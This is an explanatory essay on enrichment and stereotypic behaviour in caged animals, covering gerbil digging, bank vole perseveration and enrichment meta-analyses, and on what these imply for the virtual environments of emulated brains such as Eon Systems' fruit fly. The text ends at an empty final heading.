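# Environmental Enrichment, Stereotypic Behaviour and Standards for the Virtual Environments of Emulated Minds

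## Caged animals, emulated brains and the question of housing

Environmental enrichment is a change to an animal's surroundings meant to improve its welfare by giving it more to do, perceive or control. Zoos, farms and laboratories practise it, and some governments require it, because an animal can have food, clean bedding and good physical health and still do badly. A tiger in a small enclosure may walk the same line along the fence for hours, turning at the same spot each time. Biologists call this a stereotypy, a repeated, nearly unvarying movement with no apparent function. A laboratory mouse often lives in a plastic box with some sawdust, a water bottle and a lid of metal bars. At night it may hang from the lid and gnaw at one bar over and over. The box is barren housing, an enclosure that keeps an animal alive and clean but offers little to explore, manipulate or decide.

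A puzzle feeder is about the simplest enrichment there is. The keeper puts the food inside a container with holes or sliding parts, and a parrot that would have emptied a bowl in minutes has to work out how to get at it. Da Silva Bachetti, Viol and colleagues (2024), in *Global Overview of Environmental Enrichment Studies*, sort enrichment into five types:

- food (scattered, hidden or hard to reach)
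- structural (shelves, ropes, tunnels, nesting material)
- sensory (smells, sounds, things to look at)
- social (a companion)
- cognitive (a task the animal has to learn)

The types overlap, and the puzzle feeder could count as either food or cognitive enrichment. Keepers and researchers often combine types, most often structural with sensory.

The same review covers 2,002 papers from 2005 to 2021, more than half of them on laboratory animals, mostly rats and mice. In 79% of the papers the researchers reported that the enrichment worked, and in under 3% that it made things worse. The real success rate is probably lower, because the review relied on each paper's own assessment and studies that find nothing are harder to publish. Researchers used cognitive enrichment least, and its results were the most ambiguous. Fewer than 1% of the studies dealt with arthropods, the group that includes insects.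 This gap matters mainly for brain emulation, because the animal whose brain people have come closest to running on a computer is a fly.

### What an emulation is, and why it needs a body

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation, is a computer model that copies the structure of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce how it works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation needs only to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by any means, whereas an emulation does so through the same causal process, at a chosen level of biological detail.

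A language model trained on somebody's diary, for example, may write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

In practice the line is a matter of degree, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales: accuracy of the wiring, share of the brain's neurons, variety of cell types, plasticity (how connections and cells change with experience), detail of each neuron, neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond) and time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They deliberately leave out ethics and consciousness, which is reasonable for a technical document,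 but it means the survey gives no guidance on how people ought to treat emulations.

A brain model needs a virtual environment, a simulated body and surroundings that supply its sensory input and respond to its output. Recent anatomy suggests that the body is more than an input and output device for the brain, at least in flies. In June 2026 an international group published a map of a female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord that also records which organs and muscles the neurons serve. As The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains, the group estimated how strongly each neuron influences the others and found that the neurons driving a body part take their strongest input from sensory neurons in that same part. For example, the throat's sensors mostly drive the throat's muscles. The brain's own connections to these local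 loops are weaker, and they seem to coordinate the loops more than control them. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist in the group, described the earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat". If the group is right, a fly's brain without a fly's body lacks a good part of what produces the fly's behaviour.

The virtual environment also raises the question of housing. Even a tiger in a bad zoo gets weather, birdsong and smells that nobody planned, whereas an emulation gets only what somebody has written into the software.

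### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to copy brains into software, showed a video of a virtual fruit fly, the nearest thing so far to an emulated animal with somewhere to live. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that most of the parts are other people's published work.

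The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Shiu is now on Eon's team and also co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report. The model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, both taken from a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. Researchers in the FlyWire project traced the map, which has exactly 139,255 neurons, from electron-microscope images of one adult female fly's brain. Each model neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, steadily loses some of the total, and sends out a pulse when the total crosses a threshold.

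The recipe for the rest is very plain. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold and the same timing. They set the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ as

$$w_{ij} = c \, A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between the two, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory, and $c$ is a single constant for the whole brain that the team found by trial and error. It is a little surprising that anything fly-like comes out of this. But when the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and something similar held for grooming.

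For the body Eon used NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine works out the forces and contacts. Brain and body then take turns in steps of 15 milliseconds, about 67 times for each second of the fly's life. One round of grooming goes like this:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, and the software translates it into activity in the matching sensory neurons. Dust on the antennae switches on the touch-sensitive neurons there.
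2. The brain model computes how that activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry signals from the brain down towards the body, and converts their activity into a simple command, in this case to groom.
4. The body carries out the command for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the new sensations go into the next round.

Eon Systems concedes that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The larger limitation is that separate controllers move the legs. Eon's team and others trained these controllers to imitate the movements of real flies, and the brain model only sets how fast the body goes, which way it turns and when it grooms. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon reads a handful. The team also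 chose by hand how sharply a given amount of neural activity should turn the body.

The fly has simulated eyes, and their signals reach the brain model, but Eon calls them somewhat "decorative" because they barely influence what the fly does. Repainting its whole arena could therefore make almost no difference to its behaviour.

By the company's own account, the model also largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger or arousal. A real fly that has just eaten responds to sugar differently from a starved one. The virtual fly heads for the banana because a taste signal drives its steering neurons, and it would do the same after any number of meals. These omissions matter more for housing than almost any others would, because getting used to something is a form of learning and the stress response runs largely on hormones. Without them, it is hard to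 see how this fly could be bored or worn down by its surroundings. On the seven scales it would do well for wiring and number of neurons and badly for plasticity and neuromodulation. Eon's co-founder presented it as the first full emulation of a fly brain in a body. The technical account more modestly describes it as a platform for research and demonstration, which seems more accurate.

Another reason for caution is that lifelike behaviour may not come from the brain model. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) reports that his group at the University of Washington joined the connectome of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated animal walked very much like a fly even though its brain was a worm's, and the group calls the result biologically meaningless. A zookeeper can recognise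 a stereotypy by watching an animal because the animal's own nervous system moves its legs. If Eon's fly began to pace, the cause might lie in the brain model, the walking controller, or the hand-set link between them.

### The male fly map and the games

On 3 September 2026 *Cell* published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), the full wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, usually called MaleCNS. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had announced the map eleven months earlier. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's labour, according to *First complete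 connectome of male fly central nervous system*, a statement from MRC LMB, a British laboratory that co-led the work. The nerve cord does for a fly roughly what the spinal cord does for a person, and in this map it joins the brain through an intact neck. A modeller can therefore follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that work the legs, which the map behind Eon's fly does not allow.

Within days, programmers had connected the model to video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, made it play *Doom*, a shooting game from 1993. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how each frame of the game was fed into the virtual sensory neurons, and the resulting activity worked the controls. When the player's character took damage, the program sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a training signal. A *New York Times* report, republished by Business Standard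 as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), says the dopamine signal followed a kill instead. The discrepancy matters because it determines whether the fly was being punished or rewarded. Jessica Paquette had the model steer Mario, who mostly ran into walls. Others connected it to *Minecraft*, the rhythm game *Beat Saber* and a robot. One fly learned to parallel park after hundreds of failures, and Wormuth gave another fly $100 in bitcoin to trade.

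The fly's biology seems to have contributed very little to these demonstrations. Mineault looked at those whose code he could find, and most had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had overlearned a single track and hardly used its eyes. In other projects, a flexible artificial network added on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the behaviour. Arie Matsliah, a Princeton researcher quoted by Business Standard, similarly complains that the builders fill gaps in the biology with parts that are not biological. Some onlookers still worried that people were torturing virtual flies. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The engineering evidence supports his first claim. Inspecting the code cannot settle the second by itself, though a model with so little inside it is a weak candidate for consciousness.

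The episode does show how people choose surroundings for such a model when the data are free and an AI coding tool can build the rest from a few prompts. Mark Unthank, who made the fly park, said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do". That is fine as a joke with the present models.

The models are improving, however. In November 2026 researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia, where a team working with Google made the male map, presented a new model at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington. 许 (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* (*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*) that they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn as it walked, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern like that in living flies. This partly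 closes the gap that Eon filled with hand-set links, although the team had yet to release the model for others to test.

Emulating a mouse is much further off. Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain with a dense wiring map was one cubic millimetre, and the projects then under way aimed to map 2–3% of the brain. Two years looks optimistic, and no emulated mouse seems to have been reported by December 2026. But researchers have tested enrichment mostly on rodents, which nobody can emulate yet, and hardly at all on insects.

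Still, it makes sense to ask what an emulated animal's surroundings must contain before anyone has produced a convincing mouse. Sandberg, for one, has proposed treating virtual animals as though they could suffer as the originals do. The argument from analogy is that barren housing harms animals through its effects on their brains, and that richer housing prevents much of the harm. An emulation that reproduces how such a brain works should therefore be open to the same harm and need much the same things from its surroundings.

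## Why animals in barren cages develop repetitive behaviour

Biologists have three main explanations for why caged animals pace or gnaw, and how far the analogy with emulations holds depends partly on which of them apply. The cage may keep provoking an urge that the animal can never satisfy. The brain circuits that end one action and start the next may have gone wrong. Or the animal may have missed something it needed early in life. All three can apply to the same animal. *Behaviour-Based Husbandry*, a paper on managing such behaviour, warns that similar symptoms may have very different causes in different animals.

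### An urge the cage cannot satisfy

Laboratories often wean mice at three weeks by moving the pups out of their mother's cage. In the 1990s the ethologist Hanno Würbel and his colleagues studied young mice in the first few days after weaning. According to Feenders and Bateson's (2012) summary of the work, bar-gnawing developed from attempts to get back to the mother, and repetitive jumping from attempts to explore. In both cases the mouse was trying to get out. Because the bars do not give way, the mouse still has its original reason for gnawing them, and it gnaws again. Outdoors, it would stop once it got through the obstacle or found a way round it, which it cannot do in a cage.

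Würbel's account fits the evidence from gerbils, which also chew their bars, better than the idea that rodents have to gnaw because their front teeth never stop growing, and that the bars are simply the best thing within reach. Waiblinger, a Zurich biologist, found that neither a shortage of chewable nesting material nor the position of the food pellets, right against the bars of the lid, affected whether gerbils took up bar-chewing. Changing the age at which the young left the adults had more effect.

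The best evidence for a frustrated urge comes from another gerbil behaviour, digging. Wild Mongolian gerbils live in burrows, which protect them from predators and an extreme climate. In laboratory cages, they scrape at the corners of the floor. Normal digging almost always stops within six seconds, so researchers class bouts longer than 12 seconds as stereotypic. By that measure, some adults spend over a fifth of their active time on stereotypic digging.

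Wiedenmayer (1997), in *Causation of the ontogenetic development of stereotypic digging in gerbils*, asked whether a gerbil needs to dig or needs the thing that digging normally produces. He gave some young gerbils a tank of dry sand. Others got a ready-made plaster burrow and no sand. The gerbils with sand went on to dig stereotypically and the gerbils with the burrow did not. He then simplified the burrow piece by piece to find out which parts mattered. Waiblinger and Konig (2004), in *Refinement of gerbil housing and husbandry in the laboratory*, followed this up by comparing dark burrows with transparent ones. Together the experiments came out like this:

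| Addition to the standard cage | Stereotypic digging |
|---|---|
| Over four times the floor area | Developed |
| Tank of dry sand | Developed |
| Plaster burrow with tunnels and two chambers | Little or none |
| Nest-box without a tube | Developed |
| Dark nest-box at the end of a tube | Little or none |
| Transparent nest-box at the end of a tube | Developed |

In Wiedenmayer's explanation, a gerbil in the open wants to retreat, and it digs if it finds no burrow. Digging normally produces a dark, narrow space, which ends the urge. On a plastic floor no such space forms, so the urge persists and the gerbil keeps digging. Dry sand does not help, probably because it will not hold a tunnel.

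In Waiblinger and Konig's second experiment, young gerbils with a dark burrow spent 0.13% of the observed time digging stereotypically, against 2.96% for those with a transparent one. When gerbils had both kinds side by side, 19 out of 20 spent about 80% or more of their burrow time in the dark one. They slept there, and used the transparent one mostly to store food and as a latrine. Someone designing a virtual environment for an emulated gerbil could easily provide unlimited sand but no burrow, and wrongly believe that this was enough.

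Waiblinger and Konig also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the gerbils' droppings and found no significant difference between the two groups. The average was a little higher with the dark burrow. Levels varied so much between individuals that the study could have missed a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that the digging gerbils were no more stressed, but it is a reason not to treat a stereotypy as a direct measure of stress.

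### Trouble stopping and switching

A frustrated urge does not easily explain why only some animals in similar cages develop stereotypies. Among Danish bank voles that live alone, roughly 30–37% do, according to *Diabetes in Danish Bank Voles (M. glareolus)*. These voles turn backward somersaults, jump at high speed or pace a fixed route, typically for many hours a day. The majority do not, although they presumably also want to escape.

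Perhaps the affected voles are worse at stopping. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select actions. On the usual account, they keep a brake on most movements most of the time. Their main input region, the striatum, lifts the brake for one action, then lets it return so that another action can take over. If the brake lifts too easily or returns too weakly, an animal tends to repeat the same action whether or not there is still a reason for it. Amphetamine can produce repetitive movements in this way, and so can damage to the basal ganglia.

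Psychologists test for this kind of fault by measuring perseveration, which means continuing a response after it has stopped being useful. In one such test, called extinction, an animal first learns that an action, such as pressing a lever, brings food. The experimenter then stops the food and counts how many more times the animal performs the action. Trying for a while is reasonable, since the food might come back, but a perseverating animal keeps going much longer.

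In 2002 Garner and Mason, in *Evidence for a relationship between cage stereotypies and behavioural disinhibition*, reported that the caged bank voles that mouthed their bars most also made the most inappropriate responses in extinction, when responses no longer earned a reward. These voles were hyperactive, started new bouts of behaviour more often and timed their responses badly. They also showed signs of having learnt that a response was wrong while still making it. Similarly, people with certain brain injuries can say that the rule in a card-sorting game has changed but keep sorting by the old one. In the voles, all these signs occurred together, as one would expect if a single fault in the striatum caused them.

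That fault is inferred from behaviour, though, and a correlation doesn't show the direction of cause. A barren cage might impair the circuits and so lead to bar-mouthing. But some voles could have been less able to suppress repeated actions to begin with, or months of mouthing the same bar could have changed the circuits. Research on striped mice casts doubt on the simplest explanation. Environments that reduce perseveration in these mice also reduce stereotypy, but there is no evidence that a mouse's perseveration predicts whether it will later develop a stereotypy.

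Evidence from other species is mixed. Garner, Mason and Smith (2003), in *Stereotypic route-tracing in experimentally-caged songbirds*, found the same sort of link in birds that trace a fixed route round the cage. In laboratory mice, the link seems to depend on the strain. *Effect of Cage-Induced Stereotypies on Measures of Affective State and Recurrent Perseveration* notes that earlier studies had found it in C57BL/6 mice, a common inbred strain, but not in CD-1 mice, which also perform stereotypies. So a fault in switching probably contributes to some stereotypies but may not underlie them all.

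If Garner and Mason are right about the voles, the fault behind the bar-mouthing would also affect how the animal handles almost any other task. They also suggest that these animals may experience forms of distress that healthy animals do not. This is speculative, but an animal that cannot stop doing something even after learning that it is useless seems to have more than a bad habit.

### A deprived early life

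Early experience appears to be important, since bar-gnawing in Würbel's mice began with a search for the mother they had been with a few days before. Horses may show a related pattern. Foals are at the greatest risk of starting a stereotypy between about 15 and 35 weeks of age, a period that includes the age when many owners wean them.

The broadest evidence comes from comparing wild-reared animals with captive-bred ones. Jayne and colleagues (2013) cite a meta-analysis by Mason of captive mammals, in which the wild-reared animals performed less stereotypy in nearly all cases. This held whether they were caught as juveniles or as adults. The result is surprising, because animals that had known freedom might be expected to take captivity worse.

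However, wild-reared animals differ from captive-bred ones in many ways. They spent longer with their mothers, had more space and variety, came from different parents, and were among the young that survived. The meta-analysis cannot show which of these differences protects them. Experiments on parrots and some other birds have given comparable results, which makes early rearing itself a more likely cause. Being reared in the wild does not protect animals completely, since wild-caught starlings in cages develop a somersaulting stereotypy. Feenders and Bateson discuss this alongside the mice as another case of normal behaviour thwarted by the cage.

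Early deprivation could work through either of the other causes. A mouse weaned early has an urge to find its mother, which it cannot satisfy in the cage. Early weaning may also affect how its brain develops. In a 1976 study, Gluck and Sackett found that rhesus monkeys raised in social isolation did badly at extinction, as Garner and Mason's voles later did. If early deprivation generally has this effect, a deprived animal may still be affected as an adult, even in good housing.

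### What a stereotypy indicates about welfare

A pacing tiger seems unhappy. In *Can't stop, won't stop*, Mason and Latham (2004) checked whether stereotypy indicates poor welfare by collecting studies that compared it with other welfare measures. They estimated that over 85 million farm, zoo and laboratory animals were performing stereotypies at the time, so it would matter if people wrongly took the behaviour as a sign of poor welfare or wrongly dismissed it.

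The link between stereotypy and welfare depends on whether one compares environments or individuals. About 68% of the situations that caused or increased stereotypy also reduced welfare. But among individuals in the same poor environment, about 60% of accounts linked stereotypy with better welfare, and only about 20% linked it with worse. If half the bears in one enclosure pace and none do in another, the first enclosure is probably worse. Within that enclosure, though, the bears that pace may well be doing better than those that don't.

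These percentages count findings, which is a fairly crude way to combine evidence because a small study with a doubtful measure counts as much as a large, careful one. Also, nearly a third of the situations that raised stereotypy did not fit the expected pattern. Still, the gap between 60% and 20% is wide enough that it is hard to maintain that, for individuals, more pacing means more suffering.

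One possible reason is that the behaviour helps the animal. Mason and Latham describe two ways it might. The movement may supply some of what the animal is missing, which they call "do-it-yourself enrichment". For instance, a calf that sucks on a bar may get a little of the satisfaction of suckling. There may also be what they call "mantra effects", where repetition is soothing whatever the movement is, as rocking or chanting can be for people.

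There is less direct evidence that repetitive behaviour helps animals cope than the idea's popularity suggests. McBride and Cuddeford (2001), in *The putative welfare-reducing effects of preventing equine stereotypic behaviour*, discuss an experiment with naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids. It reduced crib-biting, in which a horse grips a fixed edge with its teeth and pulls back, by 84%. This suggests that crib-biting gave the horses some kind of opioid reward. But the drug had no such effect on weaving, in which a horse sways from side to side. The crib-biters also rested more, so the drug may just have sedated them.

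Some evidence from mice counts against the idea that stereotypic behaviour helps animals cope. Harper, Choleris and colleagues (2015), in *Stereotypic mice are aggressed by their cage-mates*, found that highly stereotypic mice attract more aggression, which harms them even if the movement is soothing. *An Exploration Based Cognitive Bias Test for Mice* describes an experiment on how mice treat an ambiguous prospect, on the theory that an animal in a bad state expects the worst. Mice that were more stereotypic explored the ambiguous arms of a maze less. However, only 26 mice took part, and those that back-flipped scored much higher than those that mouthed the cage bars, so the result may partly reflect which stereotypy a mouse performed.

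The other possible reason is that a stereotypy can outlast its cause. After enough repetitions, the movement may become a habit that the animal performs with little prompting, as a person may drive to their old office by mistake. An animal with a general tendency to perseverate may also keep repeating movements in a good enclosure. Greening and McBride, in *Stereotypies and other abnormal behavior in welfare assessment*, conclude that a stereotypy probably indicates a problem with the environment when it first appears, but that a long-standing one probably doesn't reflect the animal's current housing. An emulation made from the brain of a long-caged animal might therefore pace in an excellent virtual environment, because the copied brain would include the habit.

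Even a recent increase in stereotypy can be hard to interpret. *Effects of temporary access to environmental enrichment* reports that mice that could visit a playpen performed more stereotypy than mice that could not, and offers three possible explanations. The playpen mice may have felt worse, perhaps because they kept losing access to it. They may have been coping more actively. Or, having experienced something better, they may have wanted more strongly to leave the home cage. These explanations have different implications for whether the playpen was good for the mice, and measuring stereotypy cannot distinguish between them.

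Mason and Latham advise treating stereotypy as a warning sign, but never as the only measure of welfare, and reducing it only by addressing the motive behind it. Some vets operate on the necks of crib-biting horses to make the movement harder, but the horse then stays in the same stable with less to do. A programmer could do the equivalent to an emulation by blocking the movement in software.

### Animals that stay awake and do nothing

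Some animals respond to a poor environment by becoming inactive. Mason (1991) pointed out in *Stereotypies and Suffering* that how much an animal stereotypes depends partly on whether it tends to respond actively or passively, as well as on how frustrated it is. One mink could therefore pace along the wire while another, equally miserable, lies in its nest-box with its eyes open.

In mice, stereotypic behaviour and inactivity can increase together. Hobbiesiefken, Mieske and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of different types of enrichment*, filmed 23 female mice in the evening, when mice are normally active. Those in conventional cages were more stereotypic and more inactive than those in enriched cages. Some of the definitions were loose. Three seconds of chewing or sniffing at a bar counted as stereotypic, whereas the gerbil researchers required 12 seconds of digging. Any mouse that sat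 or lay still for three seconds counted as inactive, so some of the inactive mice may have been asleep.

It matters whether an inactive animal is awake or asleep, because a sleeping animal may be content. In one comparison, laboratory ferrets spent more time lying awake with their eyes open, and less time sleeping, under ordinary conditions than after playtime. Someone who recorded only movement could have mistaken a restless or bored ferret for a tired one. The observers knew which ferrets had played, though, so the finding needs repeating.

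Counting only stereotypies could also rank cages in the wrong order. *The Effect of Cage Space on Behavior and Reproduction* reports that at one test site, adult CD-1 mice performed the most stereotypy in the largest cage. The paper suggests that mice in the smaller cages may have given up trying to escape because of learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow harm an animal could not control. It also allows that the largest cage may have given mice more room for stereotypies that involve moving around, or that the observers may have misread some behaviour because they watched each cage only briefly. The stereotypy counts alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

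Suppose a housing standard required animals to spend less than 5% of their waking time on stereotypies. A keeper whose mice spent 10% of it gnawing the bars would fail, but could pass by moving them to a smaller, duller cage if the mice then stopped gnawing and sat still all night. To close that loophole, the standard would have to cover waking inactivity too, and inspectors would have to distinguish it from sleep and ordinary rest. This is difficult with a mouse on infrared video. It might be easier with an emulation, if the model reproduced sleep at all, because the operator could look at the brain activity directly.

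## How far enrichment prevents or reverses stereotypies

Stereotypy is an imperfect measure of an animal's welfare, but observers can count it, and researchers have compared counts with and without enrichment in many species. Enrichment usually reduces stereotypies, occasionally eliminates them, and seems to work better when the animal gets it early. The size of the reduction, and which kind of enrichment causes it, are much less certain.

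### Before and after in zoos and on farms

*Meta-analytic review of the effects of enrichment on stereotypic behavior* (Shyne, 2006) combined 54 studies of zoo mammals, which gave 63 results. In 57 of them, the animals performed less stereotypy with enrichment than without it. The average correlation between enrichment and reduced stereotypy was 0.46, a respectable effect that accounts for about a fifth of the variation in stereotypy (0.46 squared).

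Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005), in *Scientific approaches to enrichment and stereotypies in zoo animals*, found a significant reduction only about 53% of the time. Shyne's 90% counted any fall in stereotypy, however small, while the 53% counted only significant ones, meaning falls too large to put down easily to chance. If enrichment did nothing, about half of all results would still show a fall by chance, but only a few in a hundred would be significant, so both figures are well above chance. Even a real improvement can easily miss significance when a zoo has only a few animals to study, such as three bears.

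Swaisgood and Shepherdson want zoos to study their animals jointly and to alternate several periods with and without enrichment. A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a puzzle feeder from that of warmer weather or a new keeper.

Trials with disappointing results may also go unpublished. Shyne calculated that it would take 1,726 missing studies with an average effect of zero to cancel her result. This makes it very unlikely that enrichment does nothing, but including a few dozen unpublished failures could still bring the average considerably below 0.46.

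Neither review's headline figure measures how often stereotypies stopped completely, but enrichment can stop them, at least for a while. *Environmental enrichment for laboratory rats and mice* describes a ten-day experiment by Meira and colleagues, who gave male rats plastic tubes and cardboard rolls filled with sunflower seeds. At the end, the enriched rats performed no stereotypic movements, whereas rats in standard cages still did. But some of the enriched rats still gnawed the cage grid, at up to about half the rate of the rats in standard cages, so enrichment abolished their stereotypies only if gnawing doesn't count as one. Ten days is also too short to show whether the effect would have lasted once the rats were used to the enrichment.

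The evidence from cattle is thinner. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of physical environmental enrichment*, Unsal, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found 34 papers on brushes, ropes, rubber teats and similar objects for cattle kept indoors. The results on stereotypies conflicted, with some studies reporting less bar-biting or pacing and others no effect, and the review did not pool them. It did pool four studies of cross-sucking, in which calves suck one another. Enriched calves did this less on average, but the results varied so much between studies that the difference could easily be due to chance.

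Enriched calves also played more and grew faster. The size of the growth effect is unclear because the review reports it as 0.67 kg a day, but its methods section describes a standardised measure, which would have no units.

About 90% of the cattle studies had a high risk of bias because the researchers could see which pens contained the brushes. This is hard to avoid with a real animal, but with an emulation it would be fairly easy to show observers the animal's movements and hide its surroundings.

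### Which kinds work best

Counting stereotypies misses whatever else the enrichment did. A new climbing frame might reduce pacing but start fights over the highest perch. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, tried to capture this by giving each trial one score across all its welfare measures. They collected 248 trials on 55 primate species. Each measure counts as 1 if it significantly improved, −1 if it significantly worsened and 0 otherwise. The efficacy index is the average:

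$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of measures, $s_i$ is the score on measure $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Duncan and Pillay set every weight to 1, because any other choice would have been guesswork. If some monkeys show less abnormal behaviour, more friendly contact, no change in activity and more aggression, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and −1, and the index is 0.25.

The average trial scored 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. This looks low partly because of how the scoring works. A measure gets 0 if it improved without reaching significance, or if a study recorded it but never reported it. The index also doesn't account for the size of a change, so a trial that halved self-biting would score the same as one that cut it by a tenth, if both changes were significant.

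| Kind of enrichment | What it involves | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A person teaches the animal to do something on command | 0.35 |
| Cognitive | A problem or game to solve | 0.31 |
| Feeding | New foods, or food that takes work to reach | 0.30 |
| Enclosure modification | New structures or ground cover | 0.26 |
| Visual | Videos or pictures | 0.25 |
| Social | Companions, or a change of group | 0.21 |
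| Olfactory | Scents such as essential oils | 0.11 |
| Object | Toys and other things to handle | 0.09 |
| Auditory | Music or recorded rainforest sounds | 0.02 |
| Interaction | Contact with people, outside training | −0.11 |

The order at the top of the table means little. Training has a standard error of 0.13, so its lead over feeding could easily be due to chance. The type of enrichment had a barely significant effect in Duncan and Pillay's analysis of housing conditions, and no significant effect in their parallel analysis of the species' natural ecology. Human contact ranks last based on three studies, two of which had positive scores.

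The difference in results between feeding enrichment and toys is more believable, since feeding was the most studied kind of enrichment. Duncan and Pillay suggest that enrichment works best when it gives the animal some choice and control, or means something to it. A recording of a rainforest gives a gorilla nothing to act on. Animals may also lose interest in toys quickly.

Only 10% of the trials began in a barren enclosure, and 70% began in one that already had some furnishing. The average of 0.22 therefore mostly measures the effect of adding to a partly furnished enclosure. Primates living alone gained more than those in groups (0.30 against 0.18), perhaps because companions had already eased some of the stress.

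In 68% of the primate studies, the researchers concluded that enrichment had helped. They reported mixed effects in another 7% and negligible effects in 8%. None concluded that enrichment had caused harm, although some trials had negative scores. Duncan and Pillay suspect that researchers leave out bad results, or interpret them favourably because they want their animals to be better off.

Enrichment sometimes harms animals. Three case reports describe primates that swallowed enrichment materials, which blocked or perforated the gut, and vets had to put the animals down. Enrichment can also make stereotypy worse. The same feeding devices that reduced it in brown lemurs increased it in Mona monkeys.

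Combining several kinds of enrichment may work better than using one. In a conference talk, *Cultivating Complexity*, Berrio (2025) reported on 102 experiments with macaques. Adding structures or foraging devices reduced abnormal behaviour and aggression, and combining the two worked best. This helps keepers, but a trial that makes all its changes at once cannot show which ones mattered.

### Prevention compared with cure

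Shyne's figures measure how far enrichment reduces stereotypies that animals already have. To test whether it prevents them, researchers have to raise young animals in different cages and see which ones develop the behaviour. Joy Mench's group at the University of California, Davis, has done this with orange-winged Amazon parrots. In bare cages these birds often pace along the perch, trace the same route round the cage or damage their own feathers.

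Meehan, Millam and Mench (2003), in *Foraging opportunity and increased physical complexity*, tested whether enrichment prevents and reverses feather picking in young parrots. They kept two groups of eight birds for 48 weeks, one with foraging devices and a more complex cage, the other without, and scored the plumage on a ten-point scale that covered five parts of the body. The enriched birds picked at their feathers less. The researchers then gave the other eight birds the same kind of enrichment for 16 weeks, and their picking decreased.

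Feather picking is not strictly a stereotypy, although it is also repetitive and common in poor housing. Meehan, Garner and Mench (2004) studied stereotypy itself in *Environmental enrichment and development of cage stereotypy in orange-winged Amazon parrots*, and again the birds without enrichment developed significantly more of it.

A companion had an even clearer effect. In *Isosexual pair housing improves the welfare of young Amazon parrots* (2003), Meehan, Garner and Mench housed 21 young parrots either alone or with another of the same sex. According to *Welfare developments for captive psittacines* (2019), a student essay on the group's work, four of the seven single birds developed a stereotypy and none of the paired birds did. Two birds in one cage influence each other, so it is safer to compare seven pairs with seven single birds. If housing made no difference, the chance that the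 four cages with a stereotypic bird, out of fourteen, would all be single cages is about 3.5%. That is fairly good evidence from a small number of birds.

Stereotypies seem to become harder to reverse as animals get older. In a 1996 experiment on bank voles, Cooper, Ödberg and Nicol found that enrichment reduced stereotypy more in young animals than in old ones. One explanation is that the behaviour becomes a habit, since an old vole has usually repeated its somersaults many more times.

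But old animals may also fear new objects or take little interest in them. For this reason, Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, repeated their analysis without studies that gave new resources to old rodents. The explanation matters to a keeper because a wary animal may only need time to get used to a new shelter, whereas a habit might continue however good the shelter is.

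A stereotypy can also persist when the enrichment doesn't address the underlying motivation, as Ratuski and Weary (2022) note in *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*. For example, a running wheel is unlikely to help a gerbil that wants a burrow. According to *Changes in Stereotypies*, a review of how the behaviour develops over time, early enrichment can protect animals against later stereotypies, and they benefit from being less frustrated rather than from moving less repetitively.

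If engineers copied an adult animal's brain, the emulation would have no early life in its virtual environment, so any protection from early enrichment would have to come from the cage where the original animal grew up.

### Taking enrichment away

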